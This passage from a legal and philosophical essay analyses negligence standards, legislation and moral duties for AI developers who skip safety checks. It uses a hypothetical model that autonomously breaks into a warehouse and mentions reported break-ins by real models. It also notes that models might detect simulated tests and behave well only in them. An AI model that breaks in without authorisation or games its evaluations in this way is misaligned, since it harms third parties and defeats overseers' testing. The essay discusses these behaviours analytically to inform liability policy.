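That assumes the bargee should have been there. Hand reviewed thirteen earlier cases about unattended vessels. In seven of them the court had found the absence negligent, and in the other six it had not, or had at least imposed no liability. To explain when an absence was negligent, Hand compared three things: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an injury without it (P), and the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

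B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a safety check would cost an AI developer $12 million, including the cost of delay, and might avert a $50 billion disaster.

| Reduction in the probability of disaster | Expected loss averted | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | Skipping the check is negligent |
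| 0.024 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,200 | $12 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | Skipping the check is not negligent |

The developer is careless if the first row is right and blameless if the last row is, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell which applies. Even if developers had released 100 comparable models without a disaster, that record would be consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a risk of about 3% per release. That is more than a hundred times the risk reduction at which the check breaks even.

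The developer could try to calculate how much the check reduces the chance of disaster from smaller estimates. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that the model has a flaw that would lead to the disaster, the check would find such a flaw 40% of the time, and the company would act on half of those warnings. Multiplying the three gives a reduction of 1 in 2,500, which is worth $20 million, so the company should run the check. If the company would act on only a quarter of the warnings, the check is worth $10 million, and under the formula the company could skip it. But a company should not be excused from looking for a danger because it would have ignored what it found, so the calculation has to assume that the company would respond properly to the result.

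The formula is more helpful with harms that happen often enough to estimate. If the same check also had a 1 in 10 chance of preventing $150 million worth of ordinary break-ins, it would be worth $15 million for that reason alone, and nobody would need to guess the odds of a catastrophe. A developer that can't estimate the odds at all can't use the formula to work out what it morally owes.

### How courts decide instead

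Law students learn the Hand formula early, and Kelley found in 2001 that every torts casebook then in print gave it a prominent place, but judges use it much less. Wright's (2003) counts in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* add up to only 150 citations of *Carroll Towing* by American courts between 1947 and July 2002. The federal appeals courts accounted for 57, including 25 from a single court after Richard Posner, the formula's leading academic champion, became a judge there. Hand mentioned a test of this kind in just eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and in Wright's reading never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Standard jury instructions almost never include the formula.

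Hand's court soon reached the opposite result on similar facts. In 1949 it considered a float, a vessel for carrying railway cars, that had broken loose with nobody on board. The court found no negligence because floats had no living quarters and were not customarily manned. As Wright points out, this takes for granted that leaving the float unattended was not careless, which is what the court was supposed to decide. The court had produced both *The T.J. Hooper* and the formula, but it still fell back on custom when it had no better way to decide.

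Wright finds that courts usually ask who is putting whom at risk, and for whose benefit. But the formula gives $12 million saved by a developer the same weight as $12 million lost by strangers. Most people think it wrong to expose others to a substantial risk for one's own profit, even if the profit exceeds the expected harm, and juries sometimes award punitive damages against companies that do so. People are much more forgiving of someone who takes a risk for another person's sake. A rescuer who is hurt trying to save a stranger is not legally negligent unless the attempt was foolhardy, even if it had little chance of success.

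The American Law Institute's 1934 summary of tort law contained a test that looks like the formula, but Wright argues that its drafters intended a stricter one. On this reading, people doing something socially valuable may put others at risk only if the danger is not too serious, is necessary for some benefit that those at risk or society as a whole wants, and is significantly outweighed by that benefit. They must also have reduced the danger as far as they can without significantly impairing the benefit.

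Under the formula, a developer may skip the $12 million check if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 10,000. The stricter test probably requires it, because a frontier developer can spend $12 million and still offer the public essentially the same model. But the stricter test does not require every conceivable check. Twenty such checks would cost $240 million and cause a long delay. At some point the delay would significantly reduce the model's benefit, and a court would have to decide which checks mattered most.

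Wright's count shows what judges write, which may differ from how they think. Posner argues that judges were weighing costs against risks long before Hand wrote the idea as a formula. *The T.J. Hooper* offers some support, since Hand mentioned both the low price of a radio and the protection it gave. But Hand did not multiply anything there, and a jury can see that a radio is cheap and useful without a calculation. A developer that skips a check should therefore be wary of relying on a cost-benefit calculation to defend itself. Figures showing that the check was not worth $12 million might persuade an economist, but a jury might take them as proof that the company knowingly risked other people's property.

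### Whether reasonable practice already binds AI developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies are already in breach of their legal duties, because American courts judge conduct by what is reasonable even when common practice is laxer. To determine what is reasonable, the paper proposes using the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely on the guide. A companion document on generative AI suggests that developers prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of any system that poses an unacceptable risk. Frontier developers talk openly about such risks and can afford to prepare for them, but many appear to have no such plan. The paper concludes that, unless those companies have unpublished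 plans, they have breached their duty of care and would be liable for any resulting damage.

The starting point is sound, although *Behymer* supports it better than *The T.J. Hooper*, the case they use. They say that tugs commonly went without radios and that the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. But Coxe found that nearly all the tugs had radios, and Hand found no custom either way and did not make that comparison in his opinion.

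The step from the NIST framework to a legal duty is harder to defend. NIST tells organisations to apply the framework as best suits their needs, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it gives frontier developers no clear template. They also call a halt plan part of the "accepted standard of practice" while complaining that many developers don't have one. That complaint is evidence against their claim if they mean that most companies have accepted the practice. If they mean that companies ought to accept it, they need to show why a reasonable developer would follow this particular suggestion, which NIST's good reputation only partly explains.

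A jury could probably still see the framework. In *Trimarco* the tenant's evidence included bulletins from safety organisations and federal agencies, and the court thought the evidence as a whole strong enough to support a verdict. But the court also ordered a new trial because the jurors had heard about a safety-glass law that did not apply to doors installed before it took effect. A developer's lawyer could similarly argue that jurors would mistake a voluntary framework for a binding rule.

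The case for a halt plan is stronger if it rests on the plan's own merits. Writing one is a very small burden, and a company that waits until an emergency to decide who can stop a training run may decide too late. The Hand formula and Wright's stricter test would both very likely require a plan, whatever other companies do. But lacking a plan would not by itself make the company liable for the damage, because the warehouse owner would also have to prove that a plan would have prevented this release. A company might stop in time without a plan or ignore the one it has, and a plan written for catastrophes might never have applied to a model whose known faults were much less serious.

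## Who should set the legal standard for AI developers: the profession, the courts or the legislature

In *Behymer* and *The T.J. Hooper* the courts kept the final say over how much care was enough. In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally left more of that decision to doctors. The question is usually whether the doctor did what competent doctors do, and other doctors answer it as expert witnesses. If the same rule applied to AI developers, the company that skipped the hacking exercise could call engineers from rival companies to testify that they would have skipped it too.

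### Judging doctors by medical custom

The English version of the rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital. The doctor used neither a muscle relaxant nor restraints, and the convulsions fractured Bolam's pelvis. Some psychiatrists always gave relaxants, but others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent just because other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

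The House of Lords limited this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had trouble breathing in hospital, and the doctor responsible did not come. His heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but argued that it would have made no difference because the doctor would not have inserted a breathing tube. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. They thought a judge would rarely have grounds to reject expert opinion and found none in this case, so the family lost.

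The judgment drew on an earlier case about solicitors in Hong Kong. In property sales, nearly all solicitors there handed over the purchase money in return for the other side's promise to send the deeds later. One solicitor took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council found the solicitors who had paid negligent, even though they had followed common practice, because the risk was obvious and they could easily have avoided it.

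In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State went much further and held that eye doctors who had followed accepted practice were negligent as a matter of law. Barbara Helling first saw the doctors in 1959 about short sight, and in the 1960s she returned several times with irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. When they first measured the pressure in her eyes, in October 1968, she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that eye specialists did not routinely give the pressure test to patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age has the disease. The court quoted Holmes and Hand, and reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, while the damage was permanent.

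Critics have since disputed the word "harmless". Many people with raised eye pressure never develop glaucoma, and some people with glaucoma have normal pressure. If the test gave a false positive for just 2% of healthy young patients, doctors would have to follow up about 500 of them for every real case, with more tests and perhaps years of unnecessary eye drops. The judges saw one badly injured woman but no patients who would go through this unnecessary follow-up. They may also have misunderstood the custom they overruled. In 1982 the law professor Jerry Wiley published a survey suggesting that many ophthalmologists in the state had been testing younger patients before the decision.

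Washington's legislature tried to restore the doctors' protection in 1975. An earlier draft of its statute referred to the skill, care and learning that other doctors *practise*, but the final version referred to what they *possess*. In 1979 the same court relied on that change to hold, in *Gates v. Jensen*, that following custom still did not excuse a careless doctor.

A court could repeat the *Helling* mistake when it considers the hacking exercise. After hearing about a warehouse full of rotten food, jurors will think a two-week delay is trivial. They will not hear about models that misbehaved in a simulation but would have done no harm in use, or about the other tests that the company ran in those two weeks. *Bolitho* is a better guide, because it requires the profession to justify its practice without requiring a judge to design the testing programme. A developer's experts would have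 to give a better reason for skipping the exercise than fear of a bad score.

### Whether AI developers are a profession

Choi suggests that customary care may suit AI developers better than the ordinary test of reasonableness. That test works well when people broadly agree on what careful work looks like, but software engineers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable development practice, with little evidence that any school's methods are safer than another's. According to NIST's AI framework, there is also no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risks. Under customary care, a developer from a minority school would not be negligent just because the majority disapproved, much as the law accepts some practitioners of alternative medicine. Different approaches could then compete while the technology is changing fast.

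Choi's proposal would still leave developers open to lawsuits. The developers' experts would have to describe the industry's customs in open court, where outsiders could learn about them. Victims could win without an expert if the developer's practice was obviously unacceptable. Choi would like someone to compile a list of the worst AI development practices, as some organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity.

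Medicine has many thousands of independent practitioners, but only a few companies train frontier models. A minority school of AI development might consist of a single company, whose own habits would then excuse it. It would also be hard to find experts to criticise those habits. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that former employees of frontier developers founded, and largely staff, many of the leading independent testing organisations. Many of these former employees probably still own shares in the developers, and their organisations need the developers' permission to examine the models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

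Doctors who disagree about a treatment still share training, a scientific literature and a long record of patient outcomes. AI developers have much less of this, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for software developers. Until AI developers agree on what care requires, there may be no custom for experts to describe. Choi sees some hope of agreement, because the community is small and the most successful developers use similar methods. But agreement would remove the main reason for preferring a customary care standard, since a reasonableness standard works well where there is a consensus.

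A doctor who falls below the profession's standards can lose the right to practise. According to Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), American courts mostly reserve the professional standard for occupations that regulate themselves in this way, and computer science is not one of them. They compare AI developers to the manufacturers' representatives who advise surgeons during operations. It is odd to judge the representatives as doctors, because they have no medical licence, but also odd to expect less of them, because they may understand the device better than the surgeon does. Choi doubts that licences are necessary for an occupation to count as a profession.

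The most serious objection is that a patient agrees to treatment and hopes to benefit from it, but the warehouse owner did neither. Even for patients, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would think significant, whether or not medical custom is to mention them. If doctors' customs cannot settle what patients are told before accepting a risk, AI companies' customs are a poor basis for deciding how much risk to impose on strangers who are told nothing.

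Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would deal with some of these objections by creating the missing profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard. Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested, and judged none of them ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

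A licence would help an engineer refuse when a manager wants to skip a test, because the engineer could be struck off for agreeing. The refusal would carry more weight if any replacement risked the same penalty. Licensing would have less effect on the decision to release a model, which at frontier developers belongs to executives and boards. The licensing body would also have to write its rules before anyone knows which tests work, and most of the expertise is inside the companies whose staff it would police. Choi adds that licensing would shrink the pool of workers, though a transitional scheme could admit people already in the field.

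A licence also would not settle whether its holder had been careful. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case in which a patient sued an unlicensed practitioner. The appeals court would not let the jury infer negligence from the missing licence, because breaking the licensing law did not show that the treatment was careless. Licensing is therefore better suited to excluding incompetent engineers than to deciding how long a competent company should spend on testing.

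### The English statement

English law has a test for professionals, but it is not yet settled whether AI developers count as professionals. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how English courts would probably deal with unintended harm. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges. The statement does not bind any court, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential.

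The statement distinguishes between developers by how general their systems are. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman on Mondaq gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the model has so many uses that it may be hard to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

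That may help frontier developers, but the statement is much less favourable to them when a model acts by itself. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The model in the warehouse example broke in without being told to, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer could hardly call such a break-in unforeseeable. If a criminal had told the model to do it, the owner would have a weaker claim. Under the statement, developers are likely to be liable for misuse only if the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when they should have. The more general the model, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

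Mondaq also reports that a developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has actively sent out updates to deal with safety risks, which A&O Shearman thinks may surprise people. This could easily apply to frontier developers, who patch jailbreaks all the time. Avoiding updates for this reason would be risky, though, because a company that knew about a dangerous flaw and left it alone would have a hard time persuading a judge that it had been careful.

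The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement keeps the existing standard of care. A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done or, if the defendant is a professional, what a reasonable body of the profession would have done. Most of the detailed guidance that lawyers have reported concerns professionals who use AI, who should check that a system is suitable, understand it well enough and supervise its output. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a professional might also be negligent for not using AI. For example, a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours may need a reason that the court accepts as logical under *Bolitho*.

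The radiologist's colleagues might also ignore the system, but under *Bolitho* that shared practice would not be a sufficient defence if none of them could explain why they ignored it. By the same reasoning, developers would find it harder to justify not using a test as evidence for it accumulated, even if most companies had not adopted it.

### Standards and promises in American courts

American courts use written standards much as they use custom. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed a fairly small set of reported cases about technologies ranging from ladders to forklifts, and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour and that breaking one is rarely enough to lose it. Courts ask what the standard is meant to prove, whether it covers this defendant and this risk, and whether it existed at the time.

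When a standard or practice emerges will matter a great deal for AI. A Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry knew in 1974. A federal court, however, let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had already been feasible. So if other developers adopt the hacking exercise next year, the warehouse owner could use this to show the exercise was practical, but would need other evidence that a careful company would already have known to run it.

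A company's own policies can also count against it. Courts treat them as relevant but not decisive, and a departure from a company's normal safety practice can be evidence of negligence if it increased the danger. Turning a published promise into a legal duty is much harder. Plaintiffs usually have to show that somebody relied on the promise or that it made the risk worse, and the warehouse owner had probably never heard of the developer's safety framework. The courts' restraint has some value, because if every ambitious internal policy became legally binding, companies' lawyers would weaken the policies.

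The first lawsuits over chatbots are already testing these ideas. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service, and she sued Character Technologies, the company that ran it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida allowed the negligence claim to proceed, finding that the company had a duty of care because releasing the product had created a foreseeable risk. The order did not decide whether the company had breached that duty. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide how much testing or protection the duty required.

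Ramakrishnan describes the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including state-of-the-art testing on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The family compares the testing with what OpenAI had planned, while OpenAI compares it with the best methods then available. Neither comparison settles whether the testing was adequate, but a company that cut short its own schedule should have to explain why the original one was longer than necessary.

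Ramakrishnan searched for a developer that had answered such a claim by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Every defendant said it had taken reasonable precautions. That is probably wise, since a jury might well conclude that a company should not release a dangerous product it cannot predict or control.

To help victims who cannot find an expert, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Courts already allow a similar inference for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence. The warehouse break-in would qualify, and the owner would not need to know that the hacking exercise existed. The developer could still win by explaining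 its testing to the jury and showing that it had taken reasonable care. Putting that burden on the developer seems fair because it has the records and the expertise.

### What legislatures have required

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Choi quotes, would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a different kind of law, Senate Bill 53.

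SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices, and how it assesses and reduces dangers such as a model launching a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the law does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A company that promises rigorous testing and falls short can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though it could have complied by promising less and doing what it promised. The state can penalize a company for breaking its commitments, but the warehouse owner generally cannot.

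New York's legislature originally went further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a level of care that a company could violate even while following its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments dropped the ban. The version due to take effect in January 2027 mainly requires large developers to publish safety protocols, follow them, and report incidents within 72 hours.

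Neither law would help the warehouse owner much. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and spoiled food would fall far below that. If a developer did break one of these laws, a victim might try to use the violation as proof of negligence. Courts most readily accept such proof when a statute requires something specific, such as headlights at night, but how specific a duty to follow one's own framework is depends on what the developer wrote in it.

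The European Union's AI Act demands more than California's law. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must evaluate the models by methods that reflect the state of the art, reduce the risks and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it choose their own criteria for an acceptable risk, but they must justify the criteria and may not go ahead with a model that fails them. "State of the art" and "adequate" are vague, but a regulator can tell a company that its tests are not good enough, which California's law does not allow.

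European victims cannot sue for damages under the AI Act itself. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have tied lawsuits more closely to the regulations by defining the duty of care as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law. Kierans and colleagues report that the Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. National courts must therefore decide for themselves how much a breach of the Act proves.

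The US federal government has gained access to models without publishing any standard for them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, even though the order disclaims a licensing requirement. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

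This gives officials more power over a release than either state law does, but gives developers much less guidance. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework. A developer that satisfied the officials would no doubt mention it to a jury, but the jury couldn't tell whether the officials had looked for a tendency to break into warehouses or only for help with biological weapons.

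### Safe harbours

Developers want to know in advance what will protect them from liability. A safe harbour would give them that certainty by shielding a company from some or all liability if it met a published standard. American states have tried stronger and weaker versions for other products. In Texas, a carmaker that meets federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan went further and made compliance a nearly complete defence for manufacturers of federally approved drugs, but repealed the defence in 2023.

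A safe harbour could improve safety if it protected only developers that ran an agreed set of tests, let outsiders check them and published the results. Spending two weeks on the hacking exercise would then be worthwhile even for a company that cared only about money. The safe harbour would also solve the problem in *Helling*, because somebody would choose the tests before an accident, with time to consider false alarms.

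But it would be risky to offer complete protection now. Hurwitz and Lu observe that AI standards are arriving unusually early, before the industry has had many accidents to learn from. If legislators had adopted a standard at the start of 2026, it would probably have left out the hacking exercise, because Anthropic added it only after the break-ins. Under a Michigan-style shield, a developer could have read about the break-ins, changed nothing and remained safe from lawsuits. The Texas version is more suitable, because a victim could argue that later events had made the standard inadequate. Legislators could also let the protection expire after a year or so, and deny it to any company that hid what it knew.

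### The incentive not to look

Under any standard of care, lawsuits will to some extent discourage companies from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan, whose article The ALI Adviser summarised, compares AI developers to manufacturers of toxic substances. A manufacturer's test records can help victims prove both that the product caused the harm and what the company knew, and that knowledge can expose it to punitive damages. A diligent company can show the jury its test results as proof of care, but a company that finds something alarming and releases the model anyway may be worse off than one that never looked.

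Makers of drugs and many other dangerous products face the same temptation to avoid looking for evidence of harm, but regulators require them to test their products. AI developers have had much weaker obligations, although society depends on them to discover the risks because they have most of the expertise. Developers can resist the temptation. Anthropic published accounts of break-ins by its own models, and developers care about their reputations and, in many cases, about safety. Still, it would be unwise to rely on every company to keep looking for evidence that its opponents can use in court.

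One response is strict liability, which applies however careful the company was. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Ignorance of the risk would then be no defence. But Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of fault would still increase the damages, so developers would still have some incentive, though a weaker one, to avoid looking for risks. Strict liability also works less well when a disaster would cost more than the company owns.

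Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions, the risk of that harm is 2%, and the company can choose among three safety programmes. The last three columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Company's expected loss if always liable | Company's total cost |
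|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. Under strict liability, however, a company that cares only about money will choose the basic one, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Negligence does better if courts demand the advanced programme and excuse any company that adopts it. The advanced programme then costs the company $50 million with no liability, less than the $60 million for the basic one. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and accepting the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan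 expects negligence to provide a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme too, but on these figures the incentive is not enough. Punitive damages would not change the company's choice, since a bankrupt company cannot pay them, but fear for its reputation might.

Ramakrishnan therefore wants legislators to act before an accident as well as after it. The law would require companies to investigate the risks of their models and would empower independent experts or officials to check that they did so properly. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but now thinks that they are appearing.

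The article also suggests penalties that would make it safer for companies to investigate risks than to ignore them. A company that caused harm would pay extra if it had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, a company could also face these penalties for omitting a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if that precaution might plausibly have prevented the disaster. Its directors might have to pay personally.

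That last idea would overturn the warning in *Trimarco* that one landlord's safer practice does not make a standard. A single careful developer could raise the legal risk for all its competitors by adopting a new test. Developers would then have a strong reason to follow each other's safety work, but they might also copy every test a rival announced, including useless ones, and neglect better tests that nobody had tried. A legislature could reduce that danger by letting a company defend leaving out a test with an explanation written before release. The developer in the warehouse example would then have to examine the hacking exercise and record its reasons for leaving it out, even if only Anthropic had ever run one.

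## What precaution morally requires when the risk is uncertain

A developer could record an honest reason for leaving out the hacking exercise, satisfy every court and regulator, and still wrong the people its model endangers. Legal standards are lower than moral ones for practical reasons. If everyone a release put at risk could sue, millions of people would have claims worth a few cents each, and hardly any could prove how large the risk had been. Courts therefore wait for an injury and ask for evidence that the developer caused it. They also need rules simple enough to apply to every developer alike. These are good reasons for a judge not to intervene, but they don't show that the developer did nothing wrong.

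A lucky outcome doesn't make a risky decision right. A driver who runs a red light is wrong to do so even if he hits nobody. In *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the similar example of sending a heavy transport over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under it but happens to hold.

It is harder to say what is wrong with a risk that never turns into harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that such a risk takes away safe options. A driver who weaves through traffic makes it unsafe for the next car to change lanes, even if nobody in that car notices. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for the online law journal Jotwell, describes a case that doesn't fit. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. No particular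 choice has become less safe, but the patient has a serious complaint. The simplest explanation is that the surgeon carelessly put someone else's life in danger, and a developer that releases a model without a check it should have run does much the same.

### The argument for a duty to run the check

The argument that a developer morally owes people a check has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Releasing a model exposes people who have not agreed to it to a risk of serious harm.
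2. A company may expose people in this way only if it has a justification they could reasonably accept.
3. The company can afford a check that would lower the risk.
4. Other companies' failure to run the check is not a justification those people could reasonably accept.
5. So, unless the company has a better reason for leaving the check out, it owes them the check.

A developer might object that everyone exposes everyone else to risk, but this shows only that some risks are easy to justify. Anyone who drives to work slightly raises the chance that each pedestrian on the way will die, without asking them. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could violate someone's rights, and saw that any cut-off would look arbitrary to people who think stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* tries to solve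 such puzzles by separating how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. Even without a solution, drivers can justify an ordinary trip, partly because they keep their brakes in order. A driver who suspected the brakes were faulty and would not spend ten minutes checking them could not use the same justification.

The demand for a justification that people could accept may seem impossible to meet. If it required actual consent, any resident could stop all the driving in town by refusing. If it requires only the consent that reasonable people would give, some people may still have good grounds to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life, lives under a flight path and dies when debris falls from a plane. Jeb got nothing from air travel in return for the risk. One reply is that he did benefit from a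 society that leaves people free to live by their own values, and that such a society has to tolerate some small risks. The philosopher Rahul Kumar adds that airlines must take due care and that anyone they injure must have a claim to compensation. On this view, Jeb could reasonably accept careful flying but would have no reason to accept an airline skipping a cheap inspection.

The premise that the check would lower the risk is the easiest to doubt. Hansson's entry describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these figures gives a one in a billion chance that all three valves fail, but a single fire could destroy them all. AI tests can also fail together. If a model detects simulations and behaves well in them, ten simulated exercises may reveal little more than one. A developer may honestly conclude that a particular check would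 add nothing, or would take staff away from a better one. But it has to look at the evidence first, and if there is none, a small trial may cost much less than adopting the check.

If other companies leave the check out, they may have looked into it and found it useless, and the developer should consider that when judging whether the check works. If the check still looks worthwhile, the warehouse owner has no reason to accept the excuse that nobody else would have protected the warehouse either. It is also not enough to say that restraint achieves nothing because someone else would release a similar model, since most checks don't require a company to hold a model back for good.

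### Four accounts of how much is enough

The argument leaves open what counts as affordable, and how much a check must lower the risk before a company is obliged to do it. One answer is to choose the option with the highest expected value. This extends the Hand formula's multiplication of probability by harm to every possible result, good or bad, for everyone affected. It has the advantage of including people who would otherwise be overlooked, such as patients waiting for a delayed product.

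Hansson points out that judging risks by expected value rules out some kinds of caution that many people find reasonable. By that measure, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty people is less serious than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one, because the expected number of deaths is half as high. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death is also better than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than one, though most people would want to spread that risk.

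T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. An act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Nobody may kill one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, since none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as serious as death. Scanlon also thinks we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. That duty applies to bystanders, so a company that creates the danger should owe at least as much.

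Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses a version of Jeb's case in which ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of being severely injured by falling debris. On the *ex ante* view, people object before anything has happened, so each can complain only of a tiny risk. On the *ex post* view, someone can object as a person who will be injured, and the injury counts in full. About ten people will be injured, and each has a stronger complaint than a traveller who would have to take the train if flights were banned. On this view, air travel therefore seems impermissible, along with much else.

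Endörfer would avoid the ban by requiring compensation, and argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why Jeb should get it in full. On that view, if losing an arm calls for $1 million, a one in a million chance of losing it calls for only $1. This strong objection suggests that a developer should pay for the warehouse owner's food even if the developer ran every check. But a company cannot compensate the dead or pay out more than it owns, so almost all the justification for risking a disaster has to come from the care it takes beforehand.

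Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is still acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, gives more weight to the risk-taker, holding that everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. Either view could permit the release of useful AI models, since the warehouse owner probably gains from a society that develops them. It is much less clear that the owner gains when a developer saves two weeks by leaving out a check.

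Environmental lawyers have another answer, the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures even when some causal links remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

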